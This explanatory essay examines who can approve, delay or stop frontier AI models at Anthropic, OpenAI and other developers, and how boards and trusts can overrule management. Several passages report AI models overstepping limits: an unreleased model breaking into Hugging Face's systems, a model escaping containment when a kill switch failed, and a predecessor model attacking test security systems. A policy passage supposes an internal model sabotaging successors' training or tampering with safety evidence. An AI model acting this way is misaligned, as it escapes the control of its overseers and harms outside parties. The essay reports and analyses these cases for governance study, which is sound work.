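# Building Governance into Frontier AI Companies: Safety Decision Rights, Escalation Paths and Regulation as a Design Input

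## What it means to build governance into an AI company

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It has to decide who may stop a dangerous model, who must hear about a danger and how fast, and what happens if nobody responds. Building governance in means writing these decisions into the everyday jobs and procedures of the people who train, use and release the models, rather than leaving them to a compliance department that checks other teams' work.

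Governance in this sense is the way a company organises its roles, committees, deadlines and lines of authority. Developers also train models to follow rules of conduct, such as refusing requests for help with weapons, but that is a separate subject. However well a model behaves, somebody at the company still has to decide whether to release it, and somebody has to be able to call off the release.

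### From training to release

A developer first trains a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text. It then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. Staff test the model along the way. Employees then use it for their own work, such as writing code and running experiments, often before any customer has seen it. Finally, the developer releases it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses the same stages. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitors behaviour closely. After release, it adds protections against misuse.

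Safety questions can arise during training, because a capable model with access to tools can do damage from inside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold, and made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring checks every token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes), is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to computing costs.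 Such a fast alert is worth paying for only if it goes to someone with the authority to stop the run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

When an AI company uses an unreleased model internally, it must decide how much access and independence employees should give it. One danger listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that a model used heavily inside an AI company could sabotage the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence staff use to judge their safety. Outsiders would have difficulty noticing this. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating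 AI research, than the models it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days begin only when the company makes that determination, so employees may have used the model for some time before anyone outside reads about it. The company's own review before internal use is therefore important, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on it.

At release, the main worry becomes whether someone outside the company could use the model to mount a cyberattack or make a pathogen, and whether the safeguards would hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later bring out more. A company therefore also needs someone who can restrict or withdraw a model that customers already use.

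### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The AI safety nonprofit METR compared twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve cover safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

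OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches Critical when, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Critical models need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in September 2026. It judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could discover previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction.

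People have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes its own determinations as holistic judgments based on all the available evidence, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide the question. The people judging may also have reasons to prefer one answer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that one of Anthropic's own arguments for revising its framework in February 2026 was that the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. So the effect of a framework depends a good deal on who makes the decision and how they would be affected by finding that a model had crossed a threshold.

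Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish the thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but expected that regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Legislators then made part of this practice mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and Williams and Freund also trace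 New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules to the companies' documents. Companies can still withdraw promises that are not legally required. In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable.

### The compliance layer and built-in governance

Because of the new laws, some developers now keep two sets of documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with legal requirements, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise addresses legal requirements that go beyond its own policy in separate documents. The definitions also differ. OpenAI's legal document covers risks including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in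 a single incident, while Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere.

The same group within a company can play a role under two separate governance documents. OpenAI's legal framework, for example, relies on recommendations from the internal Safety Advisory Group that also oversees the *Preparedness Framework*. Understanding how a company governs itself therefore requires looking at who does what.

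A company with built-in governance makes safety duties part of the work of building and releasing models. A named person must approve a training run or a release before it can go ahead. Staff report a worrying test result through an escalation path, which is a set route to someone who can act on it. If that person does not respond before a deadline, a default action follows, such as a pause. A compliance layer, by contrast, is separate from the teams that build and release models. Its staff interpret the company's legal duties, collect evidence from engineers to check that those duties are met, prepare the filings and object when something is missing.

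The usual complaint about compliance layers is that they come too late. Barbara Sondag, in *Governance isn't the brake, it's the engine*, compares traditional compliance to a tollbooth at the end of a highway. By the time a product reaches legal review, the company has built so much that objecting feels unreasonable, and product teams learn to present work that is too close to finished to change. Sondag is a lawyer at the software company Intuit, where her team built rules about data use into the data platform so that engineers could see what was allowed before writing any code. She reports that this sped up the review of low-risk cases by 80%. She is describing her own programme, however, and permission to use a dataset is much easier to reduce to a rule than the decision to release a model that may help people break into computer networks. Her point about incentives applies better to frontier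 AI, because a great deal of money and many people's plans are already committed to a model by the time it nears launch.

One way to tell whether a company's governance is in its operations or in a separate compliance layer is to imagine that the compliance department vanished overnight. If someone would still have to make a safety decision before a release, and an alert would still reach someone with the authority to stop a model, the governance is in the operations. If none of this would still happen, it is in the compliance layer. Most companies will probably fall somewhere in between, and job titles are a poor guide. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for instance, both approves decisions about models and receives reports that staff have broken the policy, so the post is partly operational and partly a compliance role.

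Tarn, an invented developer, plans to release a model next Thursday. A week before the release, an evaluator finds that the model, with its safeguards on, has broken into a test network that every earlier model failed to enter.

Suppose first that Tarn relies on a compliance layer. The evaluator's job is to supply results for the safety document, so she sends this one to the compliance lead. He is unsure whether it crosses a threshold and asks her to repeat the test, which takes until Monday and gives a similar result. He advises a delay, but the launch date belongs to the head of product, who has promised the model to customers and thinks a result from a test network proves little. They refer the dispute to the chief executive, who is travelling and does not reply. No rule covers this situation, and on Thursday the model is released with the result in an appendix. The outcome could have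 been better if the compliance lead had been more persuasive or the chief executive had been available. But the launch would have gone ahead in the same way without a compliance department, except that the evaluator would have had nobody to send the result to.

Now suppose Tarn has built the same duties into its operations. It decided months ago that a successful break-in on this network would count as an alarm. The result goes straight to the safety lead on duty, who has the authority to hold any release, and the release software will not send the model to customers without her approval. If she were ill, the launch would wait until her deputy took over. She holds the release, and the launch slips because engineers trace the problem to a faulty filter and need nine days to repair it. None of this requires a compliance department, but Tarn would still need one, because nobody else at the company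 knows whether Tarn must report the break-in to a regulator, or by when. Without the department, nobody outside the release process would notice if the safety lead had approved the last six models without reading the results.

People close to a model can misjudge it, as OpenAI did when it left its monitoring off. A control inside operations does nothing if the people in charge of it think it is unnecessary.

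### Three separate claims

Arguments for built-in governance often run together three claims that need different evidence.

- Safety authority should sit inside operations, with the people who run training and release.
- Legal duties, present or expected, should shape a company's roles and systems from the start. This is what it means to treat regulation as a design input.
- A company that does these things needs no separate function to check on it.

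None of them implies the others. A developer can put the power to stop a model inside its operations without considering the law, and the companies that wrote frameworks in 2023 were largely acting on their own judgment. A developer can also study the law from its first day and use what it learns to design an excellent compliance department that has no authority over releases. Whether legal duties make good design requirements depends on the quality of the laws and how often they change. The effectiveness of a stop authority depends on factors such as who holds it and what pressure they are under, which would matter just as much in a country with no AI law.

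Proposals to build governance into a company tend to imply that no separate check is necessary. Sondag wants legal and compliance staff to stop acting as reviewers and become "embedded partners in the build." This seems sensible for questions that arise early and often, such as which data a team may use. If the whole company works this way, however, it is unclear who reviews the partners' work. A lawyer who has spent six months helping a team towards its launch is in a weaker position to object in the final week.

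A person can accept the claims about authority and design and still reject this one. They might want Tarn's safety lead to have the power to stop a release, and want her instructions to include the legal deadlines for reporting incidents from the beginning, but also want a risk officer or an auditor outside her chain of command to check how she uses that power. Anthropic's policy combines internal authority with a separate check. An officer inside the company approves decisions about models, and about once a year an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. That review doesn't cover whether the decisions were good.

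## Who may approve, delay or stop a model

Tarn's safety lead could hold the launch because the company had given her that authority in advance. She had a safety decision right, which is the authority of a named person or body to approve, delay, stop or reverse the training, internal use or release of a model on safety grounds. A full description of such a right covers who holds it, which activities it applies to, what evidence the holder sees, who can overrule the holder, and whether the model waits or goes ahead while the holder decides. Tarn's safety lead would have had only an advisory role if the head of product could have overruled her with a phone call, or if the launch had gone ahead whenever she failed to answer.

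Companies use words such as "review", "approve" and "oversight" for very different amounts of power. Five powers are worth telling apart:

- Someone who can recommend gives an opinion before the decision, and the decider may reject it.
- Someone who can decide makes the choice that takes effect, without needing anyone else's consent.
- Someone with a veto can block a model that others want to go ahead, but cannot send it ahead alone. Anybody whose approval is compulsory has a veto, whether or not the policy uses the word.
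- An overseer examines decisions, usually afterwards, and can demand explanations. Some overseers can also reverse a decision.
- Someone with only a right to be informed receives the decision and perhaps the reasons for it.

A veto takes effect before a release, while an overseer's power to reverse the decision takes effect after it, which may be too late to prevent harm. A company can withdraw a model that customers use over the internet, but it cannot undo an attack already carried out with the model's help. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), withdrawal achieves very little, because anyone may have kept a copy.

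### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic organises its decisions around Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. Each report covers the company's released models and its riskiest internal ones. Anthropic must explain what these models can do, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

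Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management.

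The experts recommend, the two officers decide, and the Board and the Trust have a right to be informed. Because the report comes with the internal comments, a director can learn that a staff biologist thought the safeguards were too weak. But the director learns this after the decision, and possibly after the release.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's other duties include checking major contracts against the policy, ensuring that safety work has enough resources, and interpreting the policy where it is unclear. The officer's power depends on what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree, and Anthropic's policy has no rule for that. Read literally, the officer's duty to approve relevant decisions means that a model cannot go ahead without the officer's approval, which would give a member of staff a veto over the chief executive. However, the policy has no provision on who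 appoints or may dismiss the officer, and an officer whom the chief executive can replace may hesitate to use that veto.

Anthropic follows a stricter procedure when a decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. The Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so each has a veto. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

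Requiring outside consent here seems sensible, because a company could use a reckless rival to justify almost anything. But the requirement applies only if the argument about competitors plays a "major role", and Anthropic has not said who judges that. It would probably be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy. In that case, one of the two officers who would need consent would also judge whether they need it. If they presented the case as resting mainly on Anthropic's own safeguards, the Board and the Trust could object only after the decision had been made.

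Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy requires drafting, comment, approval and notification for Risk Reports but lists no equivalent steps for these separate analyses, so the main safeguard between reports is the officer's general duty to approve relevant decisions. If Anthropic begins using a particularly risky model internally between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. That report could come several months later, although the company must also brief the Trust regularly.

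Most of this concerns who decides, with little on when they must delay a model. Anthropic has bound itself to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models capable enough to replace its whole research staff or to speed up AI progress dramatically. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often be unable to tell whether either situation applies. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. This gives no one inside the company new power, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still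 decide whether to pause.

### OpenAI's procedure

The OpenAI roles described here are the company's current ones, set out in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced that version, which applied when the company had to decide what to do about Astra. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and in late September it was still working on a way to codify its newer practices for training.

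The central body at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Before a release, staff run automated evaluations and put the results into a Capabilities Report. The group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model.

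If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that it works, and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find that the safeguards are insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

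All of these recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without the group's participation. The group therefore has no veto and cannot delay a model by withholding its opinion (OpenAI says it cannot "filibuster"). Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final call within the group when one is needed.

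Earlier in the process, the group approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. These powers are useful because a system outside the framework would not go through this review. They are weaker than a right to hold a release, because leadership keeps the final decision.

OpenAI's rule lets leadership stop or release a model without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group. This makes sense for stopping a model, because a committee may be slow to meet and the chief executive should not have to wait for it in an emergency. A narrower rule would have let leadership stop a model alone but required it to hear the group's view before releasing one. Leadership could still have acted quickly where speed makes the company safer, and the group would still have had no power to block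 anything permanently.

The Board can reverse leadership's decisions. The law has changed little about who makes them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. For details of how it governs releases, OpenAI refers readers to the same appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*. For European purposes, the directors of its Irish subsidiary now oversee these risks as well, but leadership still makes the decisions.

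OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's. However, the same leadership decides whether OpenAI has met them, while Anthropic requires the Board and the Trust to agree.

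Each company can also change its rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides under the ordinary procedure. A decision right is less secure if the person it constrains can rewrite it. Board approval provides some protection against this, but Anthropic still issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

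### One release under both procedures

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI are each about to release the same hypothetical model, Heron. Tests show that Heron could give a novice substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The safeguards block nearly all of the testers' attempts to get this help, but two biologists on the evaluation team think the remaining gaps are serious and want a month to close them. For simplicity, suppose also that Anthropic considers Heron as part of a scheduled Risk Report.

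| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report | Staff write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report |
| Advice | Colleagues comment on the draft | The Safety Advisory Group recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides |
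| Afterwards | The Board and the Trust receive the decision, the report and the comments | A Board committee can review the decision, and the Board can reverse it |
| If the case leans heavily on competitors' risks | The Board and the Trust must approve first | Leadership still decides, under extra conditions |

Neither company lets the biologists hold Heron back on their own. At OpenAI, they have to persuade the Safety Advisory Group, which then has to persuade leadership. If the group recommends waiting a month and leadership prefers to release Heron on schedule, the release goes ahead unless the Board intervenes. The framework does not require leadership to explain its refusal to the Board before the release.

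At Anthropic, the biologists' best chance of keeping Heron unreleased is to persuade the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the company's policy doesn't say what happens if the officer agrees with them and the chief executive does not. If the company requires both to approve a release, Heron would stay unreleased. If the chief executive can decide alone, the officer has no more power over Heron than OpenAI's advisory group. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to its policy.

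### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Outsiders cannot identify any body at Google DeepMind that could halt a deployment independently of its executives. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* has assigned decisions about dangerous capabilities to corporate governance bodies, and the February 2025 version listed several internal councils as examples. One of these councils may well have held back a model, but outsiders cannot tell whether a council decides or only recommends unless the company publishes who appoints its members and whether an executive can overrule them.

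Microsoft's 2025 framework was more explicit. It had staff make a recommendation and gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. Meta's framework from the same year gave the decision to a leadership team, which could ask for more information, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's 2025 framework relied on "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, but that responsibility does not necessarily include the authority to hold a release.

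At companies whose decision-makers outsiders can identify, executives normally decide whether to approve, delay or stop a model. These companies differ in how much advice executives must hear and who can overrule them. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much outsiders could learn about such decisions when a company stopped some of its work.

### The decisions about Astra

In July 2026, models other than Astra broke into Hugging Face, and the incident led to the first interruption of work on Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. A two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed,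 which included some of Astra's training.

A separate worry arose in August after new evaluations over several days showed a large improvement in Astra's coding and hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra had reached this level, but it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

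According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had also voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks.

By 18 August, the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Many other Astra projects were waiting to move into more secure computing environments, and safety and alignment research had priority. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

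Astra received the Critical designation on 1 September. In an expert assessment, it had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. It found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

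These results are encouraging, but Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the forbidden requests in the first test. OpenAI has further layers of protection, including automatic monitors that can stop a task, and somebody had to judge whether all these safeguards together reduced the risk enough. OpenAI announced that they did, and that Astra could be released with limits on its most advanced cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would receive those functions at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the limits would also obstruct some legitimate work by organisations defending themselves against attacks.

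None of the accounts of these steps identifies who decided on them. In its announcements, OpenAI writes that "we" concluded, paused and restarted. It does not say whether the Safety Advisory Group met, what the group recommended, or whether the chief executive accepted its advice.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group first considers whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it probably reviewed the findings of 7 August and 1 September. Leadership makes the final decisions, so the chief executive or a designated colleague probably approved the delay and the restricted release. It is less certain who ordered the first pause, since halting research after a security breach may have been an operational decision by the heads of research or security. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki publicly explained what had gone wrong, but that does not show that he made the decision.

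Another rule in the framework should have left less to judgement. Once a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI is supposed to halt its further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when it announced that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

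Whether OpenAI followed the halting rule depends on how one reads it. During August, the company stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. In its defence, it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and it was writing stricter controls while it investigated. But OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, and on a stricter reading it should have done so here and stopped all development until the new standard existed. The large run for future versions of Astra had already been going for four days when OpenAI announced the Critical designation. A rule to halt "until" safeguards are ready gives a lot of power to whoever decides that they are ready, and OpenAI has not named that person or body in this case.

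Whoever has authority to stop a model also needs a working way to stop it. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after another model escaped from a restricted environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed.

### Stops by executives and independent authority

If OpenAI's executives made the main decisions in August, as the framework provides, their choices are evidence against the most cynical view of such frameworks, that commercial pressure always overrides them. OpenAI delayed an important product and interrupted its research at what it described as great cost. The framework probably helped. OpenAI had published a definition of Critical long before Astra existed, so it would have been awkward to ignore its own evaluators when they could not rule out that level.

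But the episode gives almost no evidence about whether anyone could have stopped Astra against the executives' wishes. An independent veto would be visible only if the executives wanted to go ahead and someone else prevented them, and there is no public sign of such a disagreement in August. The same pause could have happened at a company with a powerful safety committee, or with none, if the chief executive thought pausing was wise.

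The circumstances also made caution unusually attractive. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, the incident was public, and the White House knew about the delay. OpenAI might have responded differently to a less visible warning, such as an ambiguous test result in the week before a launch, with no outside victim and a competitor about to release something similar. Astra is a poor guide to such cases, where an independent decision right would be most valuable.

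The case for letting executives stop a model quickly is stronger than the case for letting them alone decide when a pause should end. Executives know which projects depend on which systems, and they can move engineers from product work to repairs. A defender of executive control could also argue that the August decisions were good ones, and that an outside committee might have acted more slowly or stopped the safety research along with everything else. But once a model is paused, there is more time to consult, and further delay mostly hurts the company. OpenAI could have kept its power to pause Astra immediately and still required an independent person to approve the restart on 28 August.

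That same month, however, Anthropic concluded in its August Risk Report that no pause was required. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) attributes this to Anthropic's belief that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping altogether, although both were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first.

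The companies had different models, safeguards and recent experiences, and a pause is only useful if there is something to fix, so this does not show that OpenAI was the safer company or that Anthropic's procedure had failed. OpenAI slowed Astra under a threshold for cyberattacks, while the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern biological and chemical weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic could therefore have had a model with Astra's hacking skills without crossing a threshold specific to those skills.

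Anthropic's conclusion is nevertheless harder for an outsider to assess than OpenAI's. Pausing clearly hurts a company's business, which is some reason to believe that the company took the danger seriously. A company that continues would report that its safeguards were adequate whether or not it had overestimated them. Under Anthropic's ordinary procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve that judgement, and both work for the company that a pause would hurt. Anthropic has acknowledged that such judgements can be uncertain. In February, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

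Both companies could make these decisions easier to judge without giving anyone new powers. OpenAI already documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary. After some delay, it could publish what the group recommended about Astra and whether leadership agreed. Anthropic could do the same for any disagreement between its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. One published case of executives giving way to an adviser's objection would be better evidence of independent authority than several pauses the executives chose themselves.

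## Boards and trusts that can overrule management

At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives normally make the final decision on a release, and they appoint or manage many of the people who advise them. If a chief executive decides to release a dangerous model, knowingly or by mistake, subordinates can do little except object. A body above management can reverse the decision or replace the person who made it. It can also prevent executives from rewriting a safety rule when it becomes inconvenient.

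Such a body may exist and still be unable to act. Suppose that the chief executive of Tarn, the invented developer, orders the safety lead to drop her hold on Thursday's launch. Most of Tarn's directors would be appalled, but they can stop the launch only under certain conditions:

- They need legal authority to block a release. If all they can do is dismiss the chief executive, they may decide that one alarming test result does not justify it.
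- They need information from someone other than the chief executive, who has little reason to mention the order.
- They need time. A board that next meets in three weeks cannot stop a launch on Thursday unless the model has to wait for it.
- They need independence, meaning that a delay would not cost them a fortune or their seats.
- Their decision has to survive. If staff and investors force the directors out on Friday, the model may be released on Saturday.

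Directors work part-time, so they often lack information. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) pointed out that OpenAI's board learned about dangerous models from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appointed. The directors therefore depended on the chief executive's appointees for the facts they would need to overrule the chief executive. Leadership still appoints the group.

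Caputo's remedy borrows from American independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, which has its own income and whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms. Safety staff would report directly to the board, which would ratify their appointments. They would be protected from dismissal, and a separate fund would pay for their work, so a quarrel with the chief executive would not threaten their livelihoods. Caputo accepts that this would add friction and use resources. These drawbacks seem small for a team whose main job is to inform directors, because that job requires no power to delay anything.

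### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Two special shares largely determine who controls the company, and neither gives its holder any claim on profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, puts that majority at four of seven. The trust has five seats, reserved for people with no financial interest in the company. In late October, four people held seats: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

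A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other special share, Class F. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing new stock cannot dilute it, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among the public's shares. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Until then, an investor who wanted Anthropic to release models faster could buy every share on the market and still lose the vote if most of the founders voted together against it.

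The trust has much less power over a particular release than over the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors. Suppose they learned on a Monday that Anthropic would release a dangerous model that Thursday. They could urge the directors to intervene, but if the directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them and wait for the new board to overrule the chief executive. This might work against a chief executive who had been reckless for a year, but it would probably be too slow to stop a single bad launch.

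Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes Anthropic's trust as able to stop company decisions. The clearest published example is in Anthropic's safety framework, which requires the trust's approval when the case for proceeding relies heavily on competitors' risks. That veto exists only in company policy, which the Board can amend after consulting the trust.

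It is also unclear who makes the final decision on an ordinary release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus for the board to decide such questions. A board can normally overrule a chief executive without a special clause, so the directors can probably stop a release. But executives seem to have no duty to bring a disputed release to them beforehand. Anthropic has a board committee on safety and risk. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both elected by the trust.

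A vacancy can also remove the trust's majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the rules at the time the chief executive broke ties. If the board had split evenly over whether to stop a model, the decision would have gone to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose judgement the directors were questioning. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

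### How others could change or end the trust

Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs the trust, so outsiders have had to infer how anyone could end it. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation, as amended before the listing, that would let shareholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Any way to bypass the trustees would therefore have to be in the unpublished agreement. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper's argument that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, under a provision the magazine called a "kill switch".

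The listing gives employees a separate class of shares, which carry votes on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

Requiring two groups to agree is safer than letting the founders act alone, and Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than its investors do. But founders and employees are also the people whose work and wealth would suffer most if the trustees halted an important model. The trust is well protected against outside shareholders who want more profit, but less so in a dispute where management and staff are on the same side.

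### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's commercial company. It owns 26% of the business, but its power comes from a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. These terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state and OpenAI signed when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The Foundation can therefore replace the whole board, while Anthropic's trust can replace four of seven directors.

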